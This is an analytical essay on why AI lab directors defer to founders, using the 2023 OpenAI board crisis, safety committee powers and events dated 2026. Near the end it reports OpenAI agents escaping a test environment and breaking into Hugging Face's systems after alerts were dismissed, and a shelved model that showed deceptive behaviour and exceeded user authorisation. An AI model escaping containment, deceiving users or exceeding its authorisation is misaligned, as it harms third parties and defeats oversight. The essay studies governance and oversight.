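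Directors who are themselves chief executives have another reason to go easy on a colleague, since they may want the same treatment from their own boards. Westphal and Zajac, in *Defections from the Inner Circle*, describe this as an exchange of support among chief executives. They argue that an executive whose own board has tightened control may stop protecting others and help other boards tighten control too. If they are right, a sitting chief executive could be either a very deferential director or a demanding one, and how her own board treats her may help predict which.

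Another researcher, Richard Benton, reached a compatible conclusion from data on who sat on which boards. According to Ciciora (2016), in *Corporate board 'interlocks' lead to managerial entrenchment*, he found that connections within the business elite helped managers keep control of public companies up to 2006. But Chu and Davis (2016) found that American companies became less keen on well-connected directors in the 2000s, and that the "inner circle" of people who linked many large boards disappeared. A director today should therefore have less to fear from exclusion by the business elite than one in 1995.

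AI labs may be an exception. A director who came from venture capital or machine learning may meet the same few founders, investors and researchers throughout her working life, and being unwelcome among them could seriously harm her career. These studies of large American corporations can't show whether that happens. One useful test would be to compare the later careers of lab directors who opposed a founder with those of colleagues who didn't.

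### Founders who control votes and investors who want the next deal

Some founders have power beyond what other people think of them, because they hold enough shareholder votes to elect and remove directors. If the board votes down a release that such a founder wants, he may replace its members and bring the release back for another vote. Giving one director a veto would not solve this by itself, because the founder could remove that director or use his votes to help change the rule. That director's seat would also need protection.

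Morck argued that directors are too loyal to chief executives, and later extended the argument to controlling shareholders. A founder can be both, in which case the other directors are supposed to supervise someone who chose them, knows more than they do and can dismiss them. Separating these powers should make disagreement easier. At Anthropic, for example, the co-founders can't use their shares alone to replace the board's majority, because the independent trust elects it.

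Loyal directors, who always vote with the founder, matter much more under majority rule than when any one director can veto. Suppose a five-member board must approve a release. The founder and the loyal directors vote for it, and each of the others has an independent 50% chance of objecting.

| Directors who always side with the founder | Release stopped if three must object | Release stopped if any one can veto |
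|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 94% |
| 1 | 13% | 88% |
| 2 | 0% | 75% |

With two loyal directors, the founder has a majority, and the remaining two can't stop the release however worried they are. If either of them has a veto, there is still a good chance she will use it. These figures leave out the effect an objection may have on the loyal directors. Milgram's participants became much less obedient after seeing other people refuse, so a director who is certain to lose a vote may still have good reason to object before it.

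An investor director may hesitate to oppose a founder, even though she often has experience of other companies and the founder doesn't pay her salary. Her firm makes its money by investing in company after company, and founders who have a choice of investors may avoid one with a record of opposing founders. Morck makes a similar point about directors in general, for whom a reputation as a "troublemaker" may be worse than one as a "yes man". An investor who blocks a release at one lab carries that reputation into all her future deals, while most of the benefit of blocking it goes to people she will never meet.

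Her financial interest in the lab doesn't necessarily make her cautious either. Suppose her firm's stake is worth $1 billion, and a release has a 95% chance of raising the stake's value by 30% and a 5% chance of causing a disaster that makes it worthless. The firm would gain $235 million on average, so it should favour the release if it cares only about money. It can't lose more than its $1 billion, however much the disaster harms everyone else.

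An investor director's incentives change if she expects to hold her stake for a long time, or owns shares in many other companies that a disaster would damage. A firm that advertises its concern for safety would also lose more by approving a reckless release. Investors do sometimes want a founder replaced, usually when he is losing their money. The worrying case is a founder whose risky decisions are making them rich, because an investor director who objects then risks both her profits and her reputation among founders.

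### When deferring to a founder is reasonable

Directors often have good reason to defer to founders. They meet a few times a year and can't repeat the work of hundreds of engineers. A board that demanded proof of every claim would take months over decisions that a competitor makes in days, and its managers might start telling it less. Trust can make a lab safer as well as faster. If a founder wants to withdraw a model immediately because people are misusing it, the directors shouldn't delay the withdrawal until they have all read the logs.

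Strong founders also take risks that committees would reject, and some of those risks succeed. Morck reports that companies with powerful chief executives have more variable results than others. This can suit an investor who owns shares in 50 companies, because gains from the successes offset losses from the failures. The risks are harder to justify when a failure could injure people outside the company, because another company's success doesn't make up for those injuries.

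The value of a founder's opinion depends on how much he knows and how willing he is to report bad news. Suppose a director thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before seeing any evidence. Her own reading of the tests, which is right 70% of the time, suggests danger. The founder's reading is right 90% of the time, and he says the model is safe.

If he always reports honestly, his evidence multiplies the odds of safety by 9 and hers by 3/7, so the model is about 79% likely to be safe. She should move a long way towards his view because he knows more than she does. But a 21% chance of danger remains, so she should still object if a dangerous release would be more than about four times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

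Now suppose the founder is just as well informed but wants the release so much that he recommends it half the time even when his own reading suggests danger. He would then recommend 95% of safe models and 55% of dangerous ones. His recommendation is much weaker evidence of safety, and the chance that the model is safe falls to about 43%. If the same founder would recommend every model, she learns nothing from his support, and the chance is 30%, the same as on her evidence alone.

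A founder who has spent years on a model, and has heard mostly praise for his judgment, may sincerely explain away a bad result. A director can't easily tell from one conversation how biased he is, but she can look at his record. If he has recommended 20 releases and never a delay, she should ask whether all 20 were clearly safe or whether he would have recommended them even if they weren't.

The same founder deserves much more trust when he urges caution. In this example he recommends a delay only when his own reading suggests danger, so that recommendation is as informative as an honest founder's. After hearing it, a director whose own reading suggested safety should put the chance of danger at about 79%. A director can therefore reasonably defer to the founder when he wants to stop and question him when he wants to go ahead.

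Deference to a founder is also easier to defend on technical questions than on questions about his own conduct. His view of which model design to pursue draws on his expertise, and the board can usually correct a mistake later. But the board exists partly to supervise him. If a director relies on the founder's own account to judge his conduct, such as whether he gave the safety team enough time, the director has no check on him. The founder's greater knowledge makes this worse, because he knows which facts to leave out.

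A director can check a founder's summary of safety tests without becoming an expert. She can ask the safety team the same question she asked him, without him present, find out whether anyone who ran the tests disagreed with his summary, and have an outside group examine the result that matters most to the decision. If the answers match what he told her, she has better reason to defer to him on the details. If he objects to her asking, his objection is evidence about how much to trust his assurances.

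## The OpenAI board before and after November 2023

Four OpenAI directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 because they no longer believed what he told them. He returned within five days, and three of the four lost their seats. Several people involved have since testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early investor who claims that OpenAI illegally betrayed its nonprofit origins. The lawyers asked when the doubts about Altman began, who heard of them and why nobody acted sooner, although the case isn't about whether the directors were right to dismiss him. No other AI lab's board has such a detailed public record of how private doubts led to a vote.

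The most useful testimony comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four. He gave a deposition (sworn evidence taken outside court) on 1 October 2025, nearly two years after the events. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Some of his most self-critical answers were replies to OpenAI's lawyer, who had good reason to make the old board look careless. Helen Toner, another of the four, has told much of her side in interviews, where she has her own decision to defend.

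### From ChatGPT's release to Altman's return

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", Toner later said (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In the same interview, she alleged that Altman had hidden his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund from the board while claiming to have no financial interest in the company, and that he had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information.

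A second dispute concerned an internal safety board, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Sutskever described what seems to be the same dispute, about the GPT-4 Turbo model, but his account doesn't independently support Murati's because he had heard about it from her. He never asked Jason Kwon, the colleague whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

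Doubts about Altman began to spread among the directors in the autumn of 2023. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024) reports that executives brought serious allegations to the board in October, and that two of them said they couldn't trust him. That month Toner clashed with Altman over a paper she had co-written, which said ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to rush out their own products. Altman complained that the paper had harmed the company and looked for support to remove her from the board, as Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing* recounts.

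Meanwhile Sutskever was talking privately with Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the three independent directors. The New Yorker, as quoted by ephektikoi in *Link*, described weeks of "furtive discussions". One or more of the three, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots to support his claims. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and sent it to the three by disappearing email because he feared leaks. He wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He did not send the memo about Altman to Altman or Brockman, who held the other two board seats.

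On 17 November, Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula 1 race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, describes the scene. The board publicly explained that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". On a later call, the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, and people on the call remember him saying "I can't change my personality". Altman does not recall saying it, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*.

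Murati became interim chief executive but quickly began working to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). *Sự thật về cha đẻ ChatGPT*, Znews' Vietnamese summary of The New Yorker's investigation, reports that another investor, Josh Kushner, suspended a deal and said he would complete it only if Altman returned. The directors gave in, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Larry Summers, a former Harvard president, and Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, joined it.

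### Sutskever's wait for a majority

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before it happened. At the trial he again described having concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, so he had doubts by about the time of ChatGPT's release. He objected to the word "planning" because removing Altman "didn't seem feasible". He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession.

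The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, which reduced the number of votes needed to dismiss Altman from five to four if everyone attended. Getting a majority could still have become harder. If Sutskever knew that Altman and Brockman would vote against him, and gave each other director a 50% chance of voting with him, independently of the rest, his probability of success would have been 34% on the board of nine, where he needed four of the other six directors, and 12.5% on the board of six, where he needed all three independent directors.

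The departures helped Sutskever only if the directors who left were more likely to protect Altman than those who stayed. If all three would have voted for Altman, he had five safe votes out of nine, and the board could not have removed him. After they left, he had two out of six. Sutskever's wait makes sense if he believed something like this, and it looks much more like a calculation about votes than a failure to notice others' doubts.

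But Sutskever may have misjudged how many directors would have supported him. "Not obviously friendly" describes how directors appeared, and directors who misread one another also rely on appearances. He also said that he had not spoken often with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he discussed Altman's management with Toner. If any of the departed directors privately shared his doubts, he could have had a majority sooner than he thought.

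Sutskever at one point supported removing Toner. He remembered her paper as praising Anthropic and considered it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. His vote, with Altman's and Brockman's, would have made three for removal, one short of a majority. Her departure alone would not have protected Altman, since the other three directors could still have outvoted him and Brockman. But if a friend of Altman's had then taken her seat, his opponents would have had only three of six votes.

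Sutskever may not yet have known that Toner would be an ally, or he may have thought the paper was wrong regardless of her views on Altman. His testimony doesn't settle which. Either way, Sutskever thought Altman should go but came close to weakening the only majority that could remove him, because he judged Toner on the paper before the two had joined forces against Altman.

### Five explanations for the delay

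Each explanation for the board's slowness makes a different prediction about what the directors were thinking and what would get them to act.

| Explanation | What a director would think while waiting | What should end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Dealing with this is as much the others' job as mine | Somebody gets a specific task |
| Pluralistic ignorance | I have doubts, but the others trust him | Directors compare their views |
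| Deference | He knows the company better than I do | Another authority contradicts him |
| Fear of retaliation | He will act against me if I try | Secrecy, or enough allies |
| Missing information | I have no solid reason to distrust him | New evidence |

Within a few weeks in the autumn of 2023, Sutskever was given the task of collecting screenshots, the four directors compared their views, and senior executives contradicted Altman. The four had enough votes between them and kept their discussions secret, and the memo gave the independent directors evidence. Their quick action afterwards is therefore consistent with every explanation in the table. Only details that fit one explanation better than another can help to choose between them.

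Missing information fits the three independent directors well. They did not work at OpenAI, and Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the board never got the information it needed to do its job (*Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*). Sutskever worked there every day and, as this explanation would predict, concluded that Altman should go long before the dismissal. But missing information can't fully explain why the independent directors, who knew by December 2022 that nobody had warned them about ChatGPT, left Altman in his job for almost another year. It is also the most flattering explanation a former director could give, because it blames whoever withheld the facts.

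The speed of the board's decision is some evidence of pluralistic ignorance. The board dismissed Altman less than seven weeks after the executives came forward at the start of October. People who had trusted him completely would probably have needed longer to change their minds. Toner has also said that Altman obstructed the board "for years", so she at least must have had doubts before she and Sutskever discussed their concerns.

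The deposition is less clear about the others. Sutskever confirmed that the independent directors expressed concern when he told them about Altman's behaviour. They may already have been worried and been relieved to hear somebody else admit it, which would suggest pluralistic ignorance. Or they may have become worried because OpenAI's chief scientist had just told them the chief executive was a liar, which would mean that they had lacked information until then.

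A director who suspects that everyone else trusts the chief executive can find out by asking, unless someone is misrepresenting what the others think. Toner alleges that Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. If she is right, the directors faced more than the usual difficulty of judging what outwardly calm colleagues think. Each would also have had to check with a colleague before believing a report of that colleague's opinion.

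There is clear evidence that people feared retaliation. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he hadn't sent Altman the memo, he said that if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". One section of the memo accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave him critical feedback. After Toner published her paper, Altman tried to remove her from the board, which showed that a director could be at risk too.

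Sutskever, though, mainly described a fear of failing. He expected Altman to stop the directors from acting, and said nothing about expecting Altman to punish him. When asked about the Saturday after the dismissal, he said he hadn't been worried about losing his shares. If directors think their plan will collapse as soon as the chief executive hears of it, a promise not to punish objectors does little, but the right to meet without him helps.

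There is much stronger evidence that Sutskever deferred to Murati than that the directors deferred to Altman. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever said he "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me". As for Altman, Toner said that the four came to a point where they "couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", which suggests that they had once given him the benefit of the doubt.

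Brad Lightcap, an executive, allegedly told Murati that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour. Murati told Sutskever, who passed the allegation to the independent directors and never checked it with Lightcap. Murati had also taken her concerns to the board herself, so the directors may have heard much of the same evidence twice and treated it as coming from two sources. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than four separate judgments would have been.

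Diffusion of responsibility explains little of the delay in removing Altman. Sutskever wanted him removed but waited because he thought it impossible, not because he was leaving it to the other directors who shared the responsibility. He acted when he thought he had the votes. Also, once Altman and Brockman were certain to vote against removal on a board of six, it needed the votes of all four other directors, so none of them could leave the decision to the rest.

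Diffusion may have had more effect on how the directors checked their evidence. The memo suggested that they talk to other employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had, and didn't recall discussing it with the other directors. He hadn't spoken to several of the people named in the memo himself, because "it didn't occur to me". Like the students on the intercom, each of the four could easily have assumed that another was already making the calls. The independent directors may have made enquiries without telling him, but in that case he too voted without knowing what they had found.

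Sutskever, an insider, and the independent directors probably waited for different reasons. Sutskever had enough information to form a firm opinion but held back because he didn't think he could win. The independent directors mostly lacked evidence until executives brought it to them. The directors may have waited longer because they misread each other, but nobody has yet produced a record from the time that proves it.

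### Two defences of doing nothing

Some people think the directors' earlier inaction needs no psychological explanation because it was reasonable. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* argues that the ChatGPT release wasn't clearly misconduct. It quotes Andrew Mayne, who points out that the underlying model had been publicly available since March 2022 and that ChatGPT was a safer version of it. Employees who bet on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week guessed no higher than 100,000. The board would have had a real complaint if Altman had ignored an instruction to announce such releases in advance, but directors learning of the release on Twitter doesn't show that the board had given him one.

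This argument is persuasive about the release itself. A small launch of an existing model might not need a board's attention, and directors can't blame themselves for failing to stop something they hadn't heard about. The argument is less persuasive about the months that followed, when ChatGPT had become very popular and everyone could see that a release the managers thought minor could change the industry. The board could sensibly have adopted a written rule requiring managers to notify it before any public release. Passing the rule would not have required a majority hostile to Altman, since even his friends on the board could have voted for it without accusing him of anything.

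Waiting to remove Altman is easier to defend. If a failed attempt would lead him to replace his critics with loyal directors, and this would do as much harm as a successful removal would do good, a critic should try only when success is more likely than not. Sutskever's chance on the board of nine was at best 34% under the assumptions above. He also learned that his evidence was weaker than he had believed. He testified about the safety review, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it". A director who had acted on such evidence a year earlier could have failed to remove Altman and also been wrong to try.

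The second defence is that the board's real mistake was removing Altman. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and thought this was because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. Murati, whose screenshots had supported the case against Altman, said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he hadn't come back, according to 凤凰网科技. After a review in 2024, a law firm cleared Altman and said that dismissing him had not been necessary, according to The Decoder.

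Toner and McCauley have criticised that review because OpenAI shared no report of it, internally or publicly, and did not explain how the review reached its decision. According to Znews, there was no written report to share. People involved said the firm, WilmerHale, had looked only for clear evidence of crimes, and one person close to the review said it hadn't found Altman to be a man of perfect integrity. Summers and Taylor, who oversaw the review, had joined the board after private conversations with Altman, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Even if the review was fair, calling the dismissal "not necessary" is a weak criticism, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it can't trust without first proving that it had no alternative.

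The criticism of the process is stronger, though the directors faced a trade-off between checking their evidence and keeping it secret. The deposition names at least six people who might have confirmed or corrected parts of the memo. If each interview had an independent 10% chance of getting back to Altman, six interviews would have had a 47% chance of exposing the plan, and three a 27% chance. The directors could have asked only the two or three people whose answers mattered most, or had an outside lawyer question them as part of a routine review, though an inexperienced board might not think of either option.

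Even if the four directors acted on evidence they should have checked, they may have been right about Altman. According to The Decoder, Toner said the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety. OpenAI is therefore an imperfect guide to the case of five directors and a dangerous model, because its board was judging a person from accounts of his conduct and could not settle the matter by running another test.

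### What acting cost the directors

Under the voting rules, four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. For the dismissal to last, the directors also needed employees to stay and investors to keep funding the company, but they had arranged for neither. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning. Sutskever said he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". The four directors had learned one another's views, but knew much less about the views of the employees and investors who could undo their decision.

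They had also agreed on less than they might have assumed. In a few weeks of secret talks, they had discovered that they all distrusted Altman, but they had not settled what should happen to OpenAI without him. One or two days after the dismissal, the board discussed with Anthropic's leaders a proposal to merge the two companies, with Anthropic taking charge. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it. The other directors were more supportive, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The proposal quickly failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

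About 91% of employees signed the letter, but this may overstate how much the staff trusted Altman. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed after writing the case against Altman and personally firing him. Both may have concluded that Altman's return was the only way to save the company. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's destruction would "definitely" not have served its mission at that point. Others may have signed for similar reasons, or because hundreds of colleagues already had. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that she was the one who would decide it. If the directors had asked Murati beforehand whether she would publicly support a dismissal, and not only whether she had evidence, they might have learned how little support they would have.

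Toner also said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate the directors (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). *Fire Squad* (Al-Sibai) reports that the lawyer claimed the directors would be in breach of their duties if the company fell apart, so it would be illegal for them not to resign at once. Toner replied that even the company's collapse could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission, because the mission is to make advanced AI benefit humanity and OpenAI's business isn't by definition necessary for that. The remark horrified some people, but it answered a claim about her legal duties. A board that may have to overrule its managers should have its own lawyer, who can tell directors within the hour whether such a threat is sound.

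The directors' personal losses were small compared with the drama. Toner kept her post at Georgetown. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started a new company, and his stake in OpenAI had risen in value by the time of his deposition. The directors' main loss was the failure of their attempt to remove Altman, who returned to a board without three of his four critics. The prospect of making matters worse may deter a conscientious director more than the prospect of losing her seat.

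Later directors could easily draw too strong a lesson from the reversal at OpenAI. Suppose a director on a five-member board thinks she has a 69% chance of finding the two allies she needs, and that objecting would do her a fifth as much harm as success would do good. Objecting is then clearly worthwhile. If she concludes from OpenAI's experience that staff and investors will reverse three out of four such votes, her chance of lasting success falls to about 17%, and she stays silent. But she would be generalizing from a single case, and her objection is about delaying a product rather than dismissing a founder. A delay leaves the chief executive in his job, so employees have little reason to quit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has since had the power to order such delays, so an objector there can act on a doubt about a model without first winning a fight over who runs the company.

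## Safety committees with power to halt a release

Giving a few named directors the job of checking safety should reduce diffusion of responsibility among them but may increase it among the rest of the board. If the committee does the job badly and the other directors don't notice, the board still isn't checking safety properly.

### How a warning can fail to reach the board

Suppose a board of five asks three of its directors to review each release. The other two read the test results less closely because their colleagues are reading them. The three reviewers depend on reports from managers, who depend on the staff running the tests. An engineer who sees a model do something odd may assume that the monitoring team has already reported it. Each person has a sensible reason to rely on someone else, but the directors may never learn what the engineer saw.

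Suppose an engineer tells her manager about a serious problem 80% of the time, the manager passes the report on to the committee 80% of the time, and the committee acts on 80% of the reports it receives. The committee would act on only 51% of serious problems (0.8³), though nobody involved is especially careless. If engineers could also write directly to the committee, and did so half the time whatever their managers did, the figure would rise to 66%. The gain would be smaller if engineers told their managers less often because they could write to the committee.

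The two directors outside the committee can address the last step by asking, at each board meeting, which warnings the committee received and what it did about them.

### OpenAI's committee and its two boards

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman returned as chief executive. He was one of its first members, so he was helping to oversee releases he was responsible for. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Altman's absence should make it easier for members to question his plans, since Milgram's participants obeyed much less when the experimenter wasn't in the room. But OpenAI said company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, so its members still depended on management for information.

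In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return for allowing the change. One requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. Another keeps the safety committee on the Foundation's board and lets it require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. The Foundation's board appoints every director of the company, according to Claims Journal (2026), an insurance trade publication.

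The mission-only rule should help a worried director object, because her colleagues can't properly answer that a delay would cost stockholders a billion dollars. But the mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and a colleague could argue that a quick release does that. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, says the company dropped explicit references to safety from its mission in the process.

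OpenAI hasn't explained publicly which decisions it treats as safety decisions. The attorneys general count "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members among them, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. That wording covers whatever the committee takes up, but it is less clear whether it covers a risky test that nobody mentions to it.

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards in July 2026, as OpenAI considered selling shares to the public.

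A director who sits on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company could, at either board's meetings, leave safety to the other. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this leaves out the oversight the Foundation had agreed to provide. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so he may have meant only that the company does the research. Still, if the other directors see the two bodies this way, each board has a reason to expect the other to act.

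Some directors also have money at stake. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that Adam D'Angelo, who joined the safety committee in 2024, holds shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. The mission-only rule forbids him to favour OpenAI's stockholders in a safety decision, but a director's interest in a supplier could also incline him towards the decision that benefits them.

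The committee's members all work part-time. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to run its grants. Part-time directors without staff can question a report but can't easily find out what managers left out of it.

### Kolter's testimony

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said its requests for information or more data before a final review had also held up a model "many other times". He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

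This is the best public evidence against the view that AI lab directors have doubts but do nothing about them. It comes from the committee's chair, who has an interest in presenting the committee as effective, but he testified under oath. The reference to a "final review" also suggests that models routinely come to the committee before release. If so, members don't have to decide whether a problem is serious enough to raise, because a review is already on the agenda.

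Kolter did not say how often the committee let a model through. Two formal requests would show a demanding committee if it had held five reviews, but might show a relaxed one if it had held 50. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they were already willing to accept. Kolter also did not say who first raised each doubt, or whether other members had been waiting for someone to do so.

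The informal delays may be more important than the formal ones. A director who asks for more data commits to much less than one who opposes a release, and doesn't accuse anyone of recklessness. In the volunteer's dilemma, four directors all stay silent 12% of the time when each director's loss from acting is a fifth of her gain from the result. If asking a question is enough, and the loss from asking is only a twentieth of the gain, the figure falls to about 2%.

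If one member's request can delay a review, each member has something close to a temporary veto, even though the committee decides by majority. A committee could make this power explicit by letting any member postpone a final review once, until managers answer her questions in writing.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows about directors

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. Staff had noticed in May that agents meant to be isolated were communicating with each other. Late that month, an internal team also saw models reaching the open internet, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server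 on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

OpenAI later admitted that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It did not learn that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. One OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

There is little evidence here of diffusion of responsibility, even among the staff. The people who handled the June alert investigated it and made a decision, which turned out to be wrong. According to Not For Private Gain, staff didn't understand the significance of the signs in May. Staff who misjudge a warning need better training or stricter rules on when to stop. Reminding them that each is responsible would help little.

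Much less is public about the directors. Not For Private Gain says outsiders don't know whether OpenAI told the committee about the earlier failures or whether the committee played any part in what followed. If managers never told the committee's members about the failures, the members can't have left it to one another to respond. The members might still deserve criticism for not demanding such reports, and each might have assumed that Kolter had arranged to receive them. That would also be diffusion of responsibility, but for getting information rather than for deciding whether to stop a test.

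If the members did hear of the warnings in May or June, they may have agreed with the on-call staff that the tests could safely continue, or they may have wanted to stop the tests but misread one another's silence. Calling their inaction diffusion of responsibility would require evidence that at least some of them thought somebody should intervene and left it to another member.

The committee's powers would also matter. A power to halt releases could not have prevented the damage, because the agents did it during tests, before any decision about a release. Not For Private Gain describes a wider contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI hasn't published the terms. If the right covers dangerous tests, the committee could have ordered the company to stop these. Otherwise, even a well-informed committee might have had to persuade the company to stop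 them.

Dated incident reports, the committee's agendas from May to July, and messages between its members would settle most of this. OpenAI has agreed to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain wants the first one to explain how the committee learned of safety incidents. OpenAI had not published the first report by September 2026, when it was nearly due.

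OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident. This arrangement is sensible if the committee's members knew nothing beforehand. If managers had warned them in June, the committee would be overseeing an inquiry into its own inaction, and an outside investigator would be a better choice.

In November 2026, OpenAI began letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). This could give the committee information that doesn't depend on managers' summaries, provided the assessors report to it directly. It could also add another group that everyone else expects to catch problems.

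### Christiano joins the committee

Christiano helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback while he worked at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. He returned on 9 September 2026 as a member of the Foundation's board and its safety committee. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The restructuring agreements required the Foundation to have a second director without a seat on the company's board by late October, and his appointment met that requirement.

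On the day he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He called these estimates subjective and wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

His colleagues therefore know what he thinks without having to judge it from his face in a meeting. The committee had four members in September 2024, so Christiano would make it five if nothing else changed. On the hypothetical board of five, a worried director who gave each colleague only a 10% chance of sharing her doubts had about a 5% chance of finding two allies. A committee member who is just as pessimistic about the other three, but sure that Christiano will support her, needs only one of them and has a 27% chance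 of finding one. If objecting would lose her a fifth as much as success would gain, it is worthwhile at 27% but not at 5%.

Christiano's presence could also make the others quieter. If they see him as the member who worries about catastrophe, each may leave the difficult questions to him, and he would have only one of the three votes the committee needs. They may also discount his objections if they expect him to object to most models. His approval should reassure them more than an optimist's would. But his estimates concern the general course of AI, and he might think that a particular release adds very little to the danger.

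Comparing others' statements before and after he joined would test whether he has changed what they say. Altman has sounded more cautious since then. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises an essay credited to Altman and Greg Brockman at the end of November 2026. The essay called for limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people, and said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

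Christiano's influence is only one possible reason. The essay followed the Hugging Face incident, the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher over safety, and calls from several industry leaders to slow down. Christiano mentioned that many leaders at OpenAI and elsewhere had already expressed concern about AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Altman also runs the company, so his public statements are weak evidence of what the outside directors say to each other.

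Those directors have been quieter in public. Two days after the appointment, Сизов (2026) noted in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, that Kolter hadn't commented publicly on the recent incidents. A chair may have good reasons to keep quiet during an investigation. Christiano wrote that the committee's other members were "taking these issues seriously", which suggests they had told him about concerns they hadn't published, though a new member would probably be polite about his colleagues anyway.

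A better test would use the committee's records of who asked for delays before and after Christiano joined. If other members began asking for more delays, his example would be a plausible cause. If all the new requests came from him, he would have added his own dissent without changing anyone else's behaviour.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, according to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

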